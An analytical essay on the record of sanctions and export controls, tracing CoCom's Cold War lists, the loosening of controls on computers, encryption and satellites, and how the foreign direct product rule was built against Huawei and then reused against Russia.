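In this example, the choice of definition settles the decision before any new evidence arrives. With the same 90% and 60% chances of early harm as before, an official who starts from Pape's 4% and then sees early harm should move only to about 6%, which is still too low to justify restricting. One who starts from 56% should move to about 66%, but would already have restricted at 56%.

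All these figures measure concessions, which are not always the aim of an export control. A control on chipmaking equipment might slow a rival's industry for years without changing its government's conduct, and these datasets would count it as a failure or leave it out. The record is a reason for caution about controls that officials defend as a way to change behaviour, but it is a much weaker guide to controls meant to deny a capability.

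### Growing use without high success

Governments have imposed more sanctions despite this record. Felbermayr and colleagues report that the Global Sanctions Data Base listed about 200 sanctions programmes in force worldwide in 2013 and about 600 in 2023. By then, some kind of sanction affected about 27% of world trade. They call the growth puzzling because sanctions are costly and often fail.

Some of the increase comes from how the database counts. It adds up every programme in force, so old sanctions that governments haven't lifted count towards the total along with new ones. Financial and travel sanctions are less likely to end than other kinds, possibly because they place so little burden on the country imposing them. TIES counts new disputes instead and shows a less dramatic trend up to 2005, with a peak in the 1990s that is largely due to trade disputes.

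Low costs may also explain why governments keep imposing new sanctions. Most of the research finds that sanctions do large and often lasting damage to the target's economy but only small, brief damage to the sender's. If C in the decision rule is close to zero, a government can reasonably impose a sanction that has a one in ten chance of working. The government may benefit even if the sanction fails. One study found that American presidents gained domestic support when they imposed sanctions, and B × p leaves out such rewards because they don't depend on the target giving in.

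Expert opinion on sanctions has become more realistic. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to argue that sanctions would force Saddam Hussein to withdraw within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars agreed that sanctions would do serious economic harm but would not make Russia leave. They had evidently learned that economic pain often fails to produce concessions. Most supported severe sanctions anyway, for other reasons such as weakening Russia or showing disapproval.

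Governments have also changed the kinds of sanctions they use. Complete trade embargoes covered 3% of country pairs in the early 1990s and have covered less than 0.1% since 2003. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that governments avoid them because of collateral damage. About 80% of sanctions in 2023 did not restrict trade directly. This shift is better evidence of learning than the total number of sanctions, because governments gave up one tool while using others more. But they seem to have learned mainly about costs and side effects, and much less about whether sanctions change a target's behaviour.

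The growth is therefore a problem for the simplest version of the precedent argument, in which successes encourage further attempts and failures discourage them. If officials treat economic harm as success, they will see success in nearly every case, whether or not the target changes its policy.

Frequent sanctions could also weaken later ones. Davis and Ma (2025), in *Sanction Spillover and Trade Diversification*, studied countries whose trading partners came under sanctions between 1990 and 2020. Within five years of a surge in sanctions, the median country had added several new trade links. Countries that spread their trade are harder to pressure later, even if they were never the target, so an official who judges p from older cases may overestimate it.

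### Bans that spread through prices

Governments also restrict exports to keep scarce goods at home, and these restrictions tend to come in clusters. India restricted rice exports in late 2007, and other exporters, including Vietnam, also imposed limits. World rice prices roughly tripled by the spring of 2008, although the world's harvest had not failed. In August 2010 Russia banned grain exports after a severe drought, and Ukraine introduced quotas two months later.

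Ukraine had also had a poor harvest and faced the same rise in world prices as Russia, so it might have acted the same way even if Russia had kept exporting. Researchers call this a common shock. It can look just like contagion, where one country copies another, in a list of dates.

Export bans can also spread through prices, without one government learning anything from another. Suppose one wheat exporter will ban sales abroad if the price passes 115, and another will if it passes 125. A drought pushes the price from its normal level of 100 to 120. The first exporter's ban takes grain off the world market and raises the price to 130, so the second exporter imposes a ban too. The first ban caused the second, so this is policy diffusion. But the second government reacted only to the price, and would have done so even if the first ban had been a disaster at home. If the drought had raised the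 price straight to 130, both governments would have acted independently and the result would have looked the same.

Paolo Giordani, Nadia Rocha and Michele Ruta looked for this effect in food export restrictions from 2008 to 2011. Governments were more likely to restrict exports of a product when existing restrictions covered more of world trade in it. The pattern was strongest for staple foods, and large exporters reacted most. This fits the price explanation well, since a large exporter's ban moves the world price and its government has a supply worth keeping at home. But a shared shortage could produce some of the same pattern, because it would lead several exporters to restrict the same crop at about the same time.

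A government that learned from Russia's ban should behave differently from one that reacted to high prices. The first would want to know whether the ban had lowered bread prices in Russia, and might later use a similar ban for another product. The second would act quickly, restrict only the goods that had become expensive, and have reason to stop once prices fell.

Food bans are a misleading comparison for most technology controls. A wheat export ban makes other exporters more anxious to keep their own wheat, but when one country stops selling chipmaking machines to a rival, other exporters are tempted to supply that rival instead. Controls could still spread through higher prices where they make a good scarce for everyone, as may happen with some minerals.

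### Retaliation

Export restrictions can also spread because targeted countries retaliate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many trade experts predicted a spiral of retaliation over medical supplies. They often had in mind the American Smoot–Hawley tariff of 1930, after which more than 60 countries retaliated. In *Can COVID-Era Export Restrictions Be Deterred?*, Pelc (2020) tested the prediction with export restrictions from the first five months of 2020. His data contain 10,261 entries from 75 countries, but he counts each product and each trading partner separately, so one ban can produce many entries.

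He found no sign that countries that restricted exports to a partner faced more restrictions from that partner in return. If anything, they faced slightly fewer. The best predictor of being cut off was how many of the scarce goods a country imported. India imposed the most restrictions, but a country such as Canada could hardly retaliate when it depended on Indian medicines. The analogy with Smoot–Hawley failed because a country can retaliate with tariffs on imports from almost anyone, but it can restrict exports only of goods it supplies.

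Pelc treats the whole period as a single snapshot, so he cannot tell whether governments became more likely to restrict exports after others had done so. His results are evidence against retaliation between pairs of countries, but bans may still have spread through prices or fear of shortage. A common shock is at least as plausible an explanation for the bans, because governments all needed masks and ventilators at the same time.

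Sanctions aimed at a particular country are more likely to provoke retaliation. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens uses the TIES dataset to measure how often targets imposed sanctions of their own within a year. They did so only 73 times in a sample of more than 1,000 imposed sanctions, but the likelihood varied greatly with the relative size of the two economies. Without the support of an international organisation, a sender had about a 1% chance of facing countersanctions if its economy was over a hundred times larger than the target's, and about a 12% chance if its economy was less than a third of the target's size. With such support, the chance stayed below 2% in both cases.

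TIES does not record whether a sanction was a response to an earlier one, so Mertens inferred this from the timing. Because some of these pairs may have been hostile all along, Mertens compared each pair before and after the first sanctions. For two economies of equal size, the target's chance of having imposed sanctions in a given year rose by about five percentage points once the sender's sanctions were in place. Threats that the sender never carried out made no detectable difference, which suggests that the sanctions themselves mattered, not just the underlying dispute.

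The finding about international organisations is less certain, because organisations may prefer to support sanctions that are unlikely to provoke a response. The data also stop in 2005, when the United States imposed sanctions most often and most of its targets were far smaller. A government that expects little retaliation because it has seen little in the past may be relying on cases involving much weaker opponents.

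## How Cold War controls grew and how they were later loosened

For more than forty years, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union, which was far stronger than most targets of sanctions. In that time they lengthened their common list of restricted goods, cut it, and tried to lengthen it again. The Cold War therefore provides evidence about why governments loosen controls as well as why they add more.

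### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. Japan and almost all NATO members eventually joined. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), CoCom had no treaty and probably no written founding agreement. West German officials told the Office, which advised Congress, that a formal organisation would probably collapse because the French and others would not acknowledge it publicly.

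CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines, and had three parts. Members needed CoCom's permission to sell items in the first part. They could sell items in the second up to a fixed quantity, and items in the third if they reported the sale and tracked how the buyer used them.

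A member government that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked CoCom for an exception, and the other members discussed the request at a weekly meeting. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale, but members rarely did. In 1977 CoCom rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. A member could go ahead despite a refusal by declaring a national interest exception, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years.

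Exporters had to report sales to their own governments, which then had to bring them to CoCom. A government could therefore avoid the committee's review by not raising a sale there. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short paper from the early 1980s released in 2008, calls this reliance on voluntary reporting perhaps CoCom's greatest limitation.

During the Korean War, the allies set up a separate committee for China and restricted exports to it more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. Britain saw little point in denying China goods that it could get through the Soviet Union, and abandoned the stricter treatment in 1957. CoCom then applied the same rules to both countries, though Bown notes that their relative treatment continued to shift with politics. In the 1980s the allies treated China more leniently, until the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 halted the relaxation.

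### Why the lists grew and shrank

CoCom never published its embargo list, but two researchers, Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre, estimated its length from national lists and private interviews.

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| March 1958 | 181 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

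The figures count entries, not the range of goods in each, so they only roughly measure how strict the controls were.

The list more than tripled in just over two years, mostly after the Korean War began in June 1950. American officials now wanted to weaken the whole Soviet war economy and pressed their allies to restrict goods with only indirect military uses. In the early 1950s, NATO decided to offset its smaller forces with better technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) argues that this decision committed the alliance to controlling dual-use exports for as long as the strategy lasted.

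At first, the United States could put great pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The United States never withdrew aid under the 1951 law that set penalties for allies' strategic exports. Instead, American representatives agreed to exceptions in CoCom, which gave the president grounds for continuing the aid.

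CoCom cut its list by more than a third in 1954 and did so again in 1958. European governments had pressed for a minimal definition of strategic goods so that they could trade more with the East. The fighting in Korea had also stopped in 1953, and American aid was falling. Because all three changes came within a few years, the 1954 cut is weak evidence for the influence of any one of them.

From the mid-1960s the control list changed little, and governments loosened controls through exceptions. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, while prices less than doubled. The United States, the strictest member, requested about half of them because its firms led the world in computers. European officials called this hypocritical. They also suspected that the Americans delayed other countries' requests to protect American firms, although the slow American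 review process would explain the delays just as well.

### From products to know-how

In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel chaired by Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments proposed shifting export controls toward design and manufacturing know-how. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy Report. It argued that the government was spending too much effort on finished products. A country gains more from learning how to design and manufacture computers than from buying one, because it can then make more of them and improve them.

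The panel studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and ranked 17 ways in which technology passes from one country to another. Complete factories, licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures were highly effective in all four industries. Trade exhibits and sales of products without maintenance data transferred little technology. The panel thought that even taking a product apart rarely revealed how it was made.

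The panel therefore wanted tight control of know-how and of "keystone" equipment, meaning the one unusual machine that completes a production line. It wanted to deny exports that gave the buyer a revolutionary advance, but often allow smaller improvements, which the buyer would soon make anyway. In return, it wanted the government to stop controlling products with no direct military importance and to approve routine sales quickly. The panel thought the American control list was "still too long".

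The government adopted the first half of this advice more readily than the second. The Pentagon drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List with fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking, but many controls on ordinary products remained. A trade journal article, *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, later described the Pentagon's catalogue as "an ever-growing list of virtually every high technology known". The list lasted well beyond the Cold War, although the Government Accountability Office (2006), in *Defense Technologies*, found that it rarely influenced export decisions.

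A proposal to narrow the controls had thus helped to widen them. Military know-how is hard to separate from civilian know-how because both kinds of factory use the same methods. Officials also risked little by adding a technology to the list, while anyone who removed one might later have to explain why it had turned up in a Soviet weapon. Several allies refused to follow, saying that their laws let them control equipment but not knowledge.

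The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 gave supporters of tighter controls a new argument. The invading army used trucks from the Kama River plant, which the Soviet Union had built with Western equipment that CoCom considered non-strategic. The United States then urged CoCom to restrict even common personal computers. In 1982 the Reagan administration also proposed expanding the critical technologies list and reducing Soviet access to American academic research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

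### The pipeline and the milling machines

European companies had agreed to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy objected strongly, and European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Reagan lifted the ban that November.

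The United States had tried something similar twenty years earlier, in 1962, when it used NATO to ban sales of large-diameter pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew that Britain would block the proposal in CoCom. West Germany forced its companies to cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The ban delayed the pipeline by about a year and prompted the Soviet Union to expand its own production of pipe. In 1979 European officials still cited the episode as evidence that American controls were ineffective and overzealous.

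The 1982 ban looks like an attempt to fix the 1962 one, which had let goods through because some allies refused to join. This time American officials tried to bind foreign firms directly. That does not prove they had 1962 in mind, and events in Poland would probably have provoked some response anyway.

In the most notorious breach of CoCom's rules, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. American intelligence analysts discovered the propellers in 1987, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but agreed after learning that French firms were supplying similar machines. The extent of the damage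 is uncertain because the Soviet Union already had some quieter submarines by the late 1970s.

Japan and Norway punished the companies, but many members of Congress wanted American sanctions as well. The Reagan administration resisted, fearing that sanctions would harm American customers and that allies might leave a voluntary organisation if the penalties for breaking its rules became too severe. In 1988 Congress nevertheless imposed a three-year ban on imports from the firms responsible and on government purchases from their parent companies. Others used the leaks to argue for strict controls in general, as Lichenstein (1987) did in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

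### How much CoCom achieved

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and had served on the Bucy panel, made the best-known estimate of CoCom's effect. He wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In 1982 the CIA concluded that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The agency's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

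Pentagon officials later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. They relied on documents from a source in the KGB's technology branch. Mountain's estimate for 1978 is about as low as theirs for the mid-1980s, so the two are hard to reconcile if both describe the whole American lead. Neither estimate shows how large the lead would have been without controls. The Pentagon also had an interest in showing that controls worked and that they needed strengthening.

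The economist Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, concluded that the embargo "probably" constrained Soviet military development. But the Soviet Union had trouble using even the technology it obtained. Installing new equipment could cause factory managers to miss their quotas. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

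An official who took the Soviet technology gap as proof that controls worked could therefore be making the mistake Jervis describes, which is to notice a result but miss its cause. The error would matter most if the next country targeted were better at absorbing technology than the Soviet Union.

### Do selective controls always expand?

Lind and Mastanduno, whose article appeared in the *Texas National Security Review*, argue that selective controls tend to expand and then weaken. They give three reasons for the expansion:

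- Civilian technology also strengthens a country's military, so officials find it hard to stop at military goods.
- Presidents use controls to respond to crises and other foreign-policy disputes.
- Politicians gain by pointing out gaps, which makes officials reluctant to remove anything.

Some argue that as controls expand, officials have more applications to judge, allies lose more trade, enforcement weakens, and more firms and governments look for ways to avoid the controls.

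CoCom's list fits this account only in part. It fell from 285 items in 1952 to 149 in 1976, and the CIA described the overall trend until 1979 as gradual liberalisation. The main pushes for expansion came with the Korean War and after the invasion of Afghanistan, which is consistent with officials mainly reacting to a growing threat. The Bucy Report is better evidence for an internal tendency to expand, because the Pentagon began its new list during détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s.

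The evidence linking the expansion of controls to their weakening is also mixed. The pipeline dispute supports the link, since the United States had gone well beyond what its allies had agreed to control, but the French machine sales do not. France defended the sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limit, that détente was in vogue and that CoCom worked badly anyway. This defense sounds more like a government taking advantage of lax rules than one rebelling against broad ones. Lind and Mastanduno also say that exceptions rose to thousands a year in the 1970s, but the Office of Technology Assessment's annual figures for 1974–78 never exceed 1,646 approvals.

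Lind and Mastanduno expect the same problems to be worse with China. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of the allies' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly, but the Netherlands and Germany face no such threat from China. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, while today's governments announce chip controls separately, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. China has also been much better than the Soviet Union at using foreign technology.

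These differences strongly suggest that controls on China will be harder to maintain, but they are weaker evidence that the controls must keep expanding. Lind and Mastanduno thought in 2025 that controls would probably grow further under President Trump, but noted that he had just reversed his restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on minerals. A government that uses controls to bargain can also narrow them suddenly. The United States has more power over foreign chipmakers than it had over European pipeline suppliers, because almost every chip factory depends on American tools or software. That power could delay the defections by allies that Lind and Mastanduno expect, though it would do little to stop China from developing its own suppliers.

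They advise against creating a formal successor to CoCom, as the export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed, because they believe it would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides openly and some would refuse.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Support for CoCom's dual-use controls faded as the Soviet bloc broke up. In 1991 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, suggested that the allies cut the industrial list sharply and generally approve sales of the remaining items if they could verify how the buyer used them. CoCom had already agreed in 1990 to replace its industrial list with a shorter one, and it dissolved in 1994.

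In 1995, thirty-three countries, including Russia, agreed on a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they had met. It began operating the next year. Its members share information and agree on common lists, but each decides for itself whether to allow an export, and none can veto another's sale. The arrangement names no target country.

Bown explains that a dual-use item must meet four conditions to go on the list: it should not be readily available from countries outside the arrangement, members should be able to control it effectively, they should be able to describe it clearly and objectively, and no other control regime should already cover it. These conditions discourage ineffective unilateral controls, but they are poorly suited to fast-moving technologies that are hard to define.

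The Wassenaar Arrangement was designed to keep weapons technology from states such as North Korea and Iran, and it is much less useful against a major power. China is not a member, and Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the control lists. The United States has therefore pursued its controls on China mostly outside the arrangement.

### Computers, encryption and satellites

The United States controlled computer exports by performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 the Clinton administration required a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. It raised this threshold several times from 1999, and in January 2002 the Bush administration raised it to 190,000 MTOPS.

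A fixed performance limit becomes stricter as computers improve, because ordinary machines start to exceed it. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer as powerful enough to fall under the export rules. To keep the control equally strict between 1996 and 2002, the government would have had to raise the limit eightfold if performance doubled every two years, or sixteenfold if it doubled every 18 months. It actually raised the limit about 27-fold, so the control did loosen, but much of the increase only kept pace with technology.

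The government also loosened its controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition until late 1996. For years, American companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student used spare computers to break a message protected by such a key in about eight days. In January 2000 the government began letting companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries, once the products had undergone a technical review.

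Software companies had complained for years that export controls on encryption lost them sales. They also pointed out that foreign firms were selling strong encryption and that online shopping needed it. Opponents were challenging the rules in court as a restriction on free speech. The companies' losses may have been less persuasive than the evidence that the controls no longer kept encryption from anyone.

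The United States loosened its controls on communications satellites, then tightened them again. By 1996 President Clinton had moved the satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which licenses exports more readily. Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed in 1995 and 1996, and a congressional committee later found that the satellite makers had passed on useful rocket know-how while helping to investigate the failures. The Bucy Report had considered this kind of active technical help the most dangerous, but Congress tightened controls on the product as well, returning satellites to the munitions list in March 1999.

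The American share of the world satellite market then fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, which Lind and Mastanduno attribute to the restrictions. The restrictions probably caused some of the fall, because a European manufacturer began selling satellites without American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. But the comparison starts from a single year, and buyers order so few large satellites that a few contracts can change the shares considerably. If they order 20 in a year, each order accounts for five percentage points. The telecoms crash after 2000 also reduced demand, while European manufacturers were merging and becoming stronger competitors. A better test would compare customers who wanted the option of a Chinese launch with those who didn't.

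In January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites between export control lists, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014.

### Whether visible costs lead to looser controls

Exporters' losses can make a control look less worthwhile, just as harm to the target can make it look more worthwhile. In the decision rule, visible losses raise the official's estimate of C, the running cost. An official who discovers that they underestimated the losses from one control might then doubt other controls.

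However, the losses that export controls cause are harder to notice than the leaks they are meant to prevent. A Soviet propeller made on a Japanese machine is a specific object that can be traced to those responsible, while a lost sale is only one that might have happened under different rules. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* points out that the costs of controls are harder to measure than the benefits because they arise from complicated relationships among Western countries and may include lower investment and less innovation years later.

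In January 1987, a study estimated that export controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985. The Toshiba case became public soon afterwards and attracted far more attention in Congress. The cost argument had some effect, since the 1988 trade law eased some controls on exports to allies, but larger reductions in controls on the Soviet bloc came only as the Soviet threat faded.

Other things besides costs had changed when the United States loosened its controls in the 1990s. Russia seemed much less dangerous than the Soviet Union had, which lowered B, the benefit of a successful control. Cheap computers and foreign encryption lowered p, the chance that a control would have a lasting effect. Satellites are the best test of the effect of cost alone, because Congress still worried about China. American companies complained about the satellite controls for well over a decade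 before Congress relented.

Loosening controls on one technology did not reliably lead to loosening them on another. Congress tightened the rules for satellites while the Clinton administration was relaxing those for computers and encryption. One reason may be that exporters mostly lobby for their own products. A computer company gains little from easier satellite exports, but an official who believes in controls can apply the same method to any industry.

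The Obama administration's reform of export controls, which began in 2009, is the clearest case of costs affecting policy more widely. Its supporters often cited the satellite industry's losses, and the reform also moved many aircraft and engine parts to the Commerce Department's list. American companies gained easier access to customers in friendly countries, but the 2013 law still barred satellite exports to China and launches there, the restriction that had started the dispute.

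## How the rule used against Huawei was reused against Russia and China

In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from equipping a Soviet gas pipeline, but gave up within five months. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to forbid chipmakers around the world from supplying Huawei without a licence, and most complied. The Commerce Department has since adapted the rule for Russia, Iran and China's advanced computing industry. Each version has a published text, and officials discussed some of them in public, so readers can check which parts of a later control came from an earlier one.

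### ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and the listing of Huawei

Before it used the rule against Huawei, the United States used a different measure, a denial order, against ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE had sold Iran equipment containing American chips, in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine in March 2017. American officials later caught it breaking the settlement and making false statements, and in April 2018 the Commerce Department issued the denial order, which barred American companies from supplying ZTE at all. ZTE could not build its products without American chips. Within months, the company went from profitable and growing to nearly bankrupt, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*.

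President Trump then stepped in at the personal request of Xi Jinping, China's leader. The department lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion and agreed to replace its board. The episode showed that the United States could stop a large Chinese company by cutting off its supply of chips, and that a president might trade such a control away.

In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese maker of memory chips, on the Entity List. The department argued that Jinhua's output could threaten the survival of American suppliers of chips for military systems. This stretched the idea of a security threat to include commercial competition, regardless of how Jinhua's chips would be used. American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's new factory stalled. American prosecutors also accused the company of using secrets stolen from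 Micron, an American rival, but a US judge acquitted it of economic espionage in 2024.

The United States added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019, and another 46 affiliates in August. The original accusation, similar to the one against ZTE, was that Huawei had made sales to Iran, lied to American officials and destroyed evidence. Those alleged offences are enough to explain the listing, and there is little public evidence that officials chose it because of what had happened to ZTE.

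The listing of Huawei also worked much less well than the measure against ZTE, because ZTE depended on American chips while Huawei designed many of its own. A listing covers American goods and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, so Intel and Qualcomm could keep selling Huawei many chips they made outside the United States. Huawei replaced other American chips with its own designs, which it developed with American software and had made abroad, mainly by TSMC in Taiwan. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that American suppliers were losing sales mainly to these replacements. Huawei still sold 240 million phones in 2019.

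### The three tests

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. It applies American export controls to an item made abroad, depending on what the item is, what inputs were used to make it, and who it is for. The original version sets a narrow test for each. The United States must control the item for national security reasons, it must control the American technology used to make the item for the same reasons, and the item must be going to one of a group of countries that includes China and Russia.

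An item can meet the test of inputs without containing any American parts if the factory that made it used essential equipment derived from American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts equipment used at any stage of production, including testing, as essential. Under that definition, hardly any chip factory in the world could be considered free of American technology.

Suppose TSMC uses American machines to make a phone processor for Huawei. The original rule covers the destination and may cover the machines, but it applies only to products controlled for national security, and an ordinary phone processor is not one of them. TSMC can therefore ship it without U.S. government approval.

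In May 2020 BIS wrote a version for Huawei without that test. The text in the Federal Register (2020) lists three criteria for the existing rule and two for the new control, which are the American technology used and knowledge that the item is going to a company marked "footnote 1" on the Entity List. TSMC now needed a licence for the processor if Huawei had designed it, but not if another company had designed it and Huawei bought it off the shelf. BIS removed the design condition in August, so that the rule covered anything made with the specified technology if a listed Huawei company took part in the deal. The official summary, reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), describes the revision as a response to public comments.

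| Version | What was made | With what American inputs | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1959 | Items controlled for national security | Technology controlled for national security | China, Russia and certain other countries |
| Huawei, May 2020 | Anything based on a Huawei design | Specified electronics, computing and telecoms technology | Listed Huawei companies |
| Huawei, August 2020 | Anything | The same | Any deal involving a listed Huawei company |
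| Russia, February 2022 | Items in seven of the control list's ten categories | Technology in the same seven categories | Anyone in Russia |
| Russian military, February 2022 | Almost anything except food and medicine | Technology anywhere on the control list | Listed military users |
| Advanced computing, October 2022 | Advanced chips and computers containing them | Specified electronics, computing and telecoms technology | China |
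| Supercomputing, October 2022 | Anything | The same | 28 listed Chinese organisations |
| Chipmaking, December 2024 | Specified chipmaking equipment | Specified technology | China, with wider coverage for listed chip factories |

BIS applied the rule only to named buyers when it dropped the limits on product type, and it limited the products again when it extended the rule to a whole country, so the rule did not simply get broader each time.

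Each of the two 2020 changes closed a route that Huawei was known to be using. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, defended the first by saying that Huawei had stepped up its efforts to undermine the listing but still depended on American technology. But BIS still let foundries deliver chips already in production until mid-September, and Huawei used the summer to build an enormous stockpile.

### From Huawei to Russia

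The damage showed in 2021, when Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% from the year before. Huawei had led the world in phone sales for part of 2020, but by January 2022 it was tenth. China did not lose all of this business, because Honor kept selling phones after Huawei sold it. Still, the drop in revenue was striking, and Huawei announced it in December 2021, as Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine.

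Within weeks, American officials told the Washington Post, in a report carried by Stars and Stripes (2022), that they were working with European and Asian allies on a version of the rule for Russian industries such as aviation and shipping. The report described the rule as a weapon used only once before and cited Huawei's fall in revenue. Reuters' *The US export rule that hammered Huawei teed up to hit Russia* (2022) also linked the Huawei case to the plans for Russia, as did Froehlich's *Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2022), a trade lawyer's commentary that asked whether Russia was "the next Huawei". After the invasion, ArentFox Schiff's *Foreign Direct Product Rules for Russia* said that the rule's effectiveness against Huawei had apparently spurred the government to write two more.

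Most of this is commentary, and it shows only that the comparison was popular. The officials' own remarks are better evidence, because they made them before the decision and were describing what they were drafting. The regulations are further evidence. On 3 February 2022, three weeks before the invasion, BIS gathered its scattered foreign direct product rules into one section and named each one. By then there were four, including versions for military items and satellites added in 2013 and 2014. *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items Outside* (2022), a client alert from the law firm Akin Gump, observed that the new layout would make it easier to extend the rules to Russia. The Huawei version applied to any company with the right footnote and did not mention Huawei by name, so BIS could reuse the method by adding footnotes. In the decision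 rule, this lowers F, the one-off cost of a new control.

Officials also had good reasons to think the method would suit Russia. American companies sold Russia very little, so an ordinary embargo like the one on Iran, which the administration was also considering, would have had little effect unless other countries joined. But Russia bought chips made elsewhere with American tools. Its military used a processor called Elbrus, which Russians designed and TSMC manufactured, much as TSMC had manufactured chips that Huawei designed.

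BIS issued two versions of the rule on 24 February, the day of the invasion. One covered the whole country, and the other covered listed military users. Even unlisted everyday goods needed a licence if they were for those users, and BIS would always refuse it. BIS expected the countrywide version to produce about 2,000 licence applications a year, compared with 350 for its new restrictions on ordinary American exports to Russia. It applied both versions to Belarus in March, and extended the method to Iran in February 2023 because Iran was supplying Russia with drones.

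Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the countrywide version "the Huawei rule on steroids". But Kilcrease (2022), in *NOTEWORTHY*, also pointed out that BIS had added an exemption for countries that promised similar controls, which the original rule lacked. The first countries exempted were the European Union's 27 members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand.

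The rival explanation, that Russia's invasion would have brought severe controls anyway, is plainly right about the timing, but much of the method came from the Huawei case. The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) gives the invasion as the reason for the controls and cites, as the earlier case, the restrictions that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Those restrictions had no countrywide rule for foreign-made goods. Without the 2020 Huawei rule, BIS would have had to invent and defend a new kind of control in a few weeks, and might have settled for something narrower.

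Robert Atkinson, who led a technology policy think tank, was among those who warned at the time that the method would lose force with repeated use. He compared it to a magic power that weakens with use, because other countries would look for suppliers outside American control. If he is right, each reuse lowers F but raises the running cost, C, of every version in force.

### What the controls did to Russia

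Most early claims about the controls' effect came from the people running them. In spring 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated President Biden's forecast that the United States and its partners would cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. Commerce officials later wrote in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, that the controls had made it harder for Russia to repair and replace its weapons. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, offered the indirect evidence that Russia was turning for weapons to countries it used to supply. He compared the controls to an anaconda slowly squeezing the Russian military. He also said that a CNAS report published that month had concluded that the controls' effect was still unclear.

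Russia continued to obtain chips, and Ukrainian investigators kept finding Western components in Russian missiles and drones. Many of these components had reached Russia through traders in China and Hong Kong. Analysts had predicted this route before the war, when China already supplied about 70% of Russia's imported computers and smartphones.

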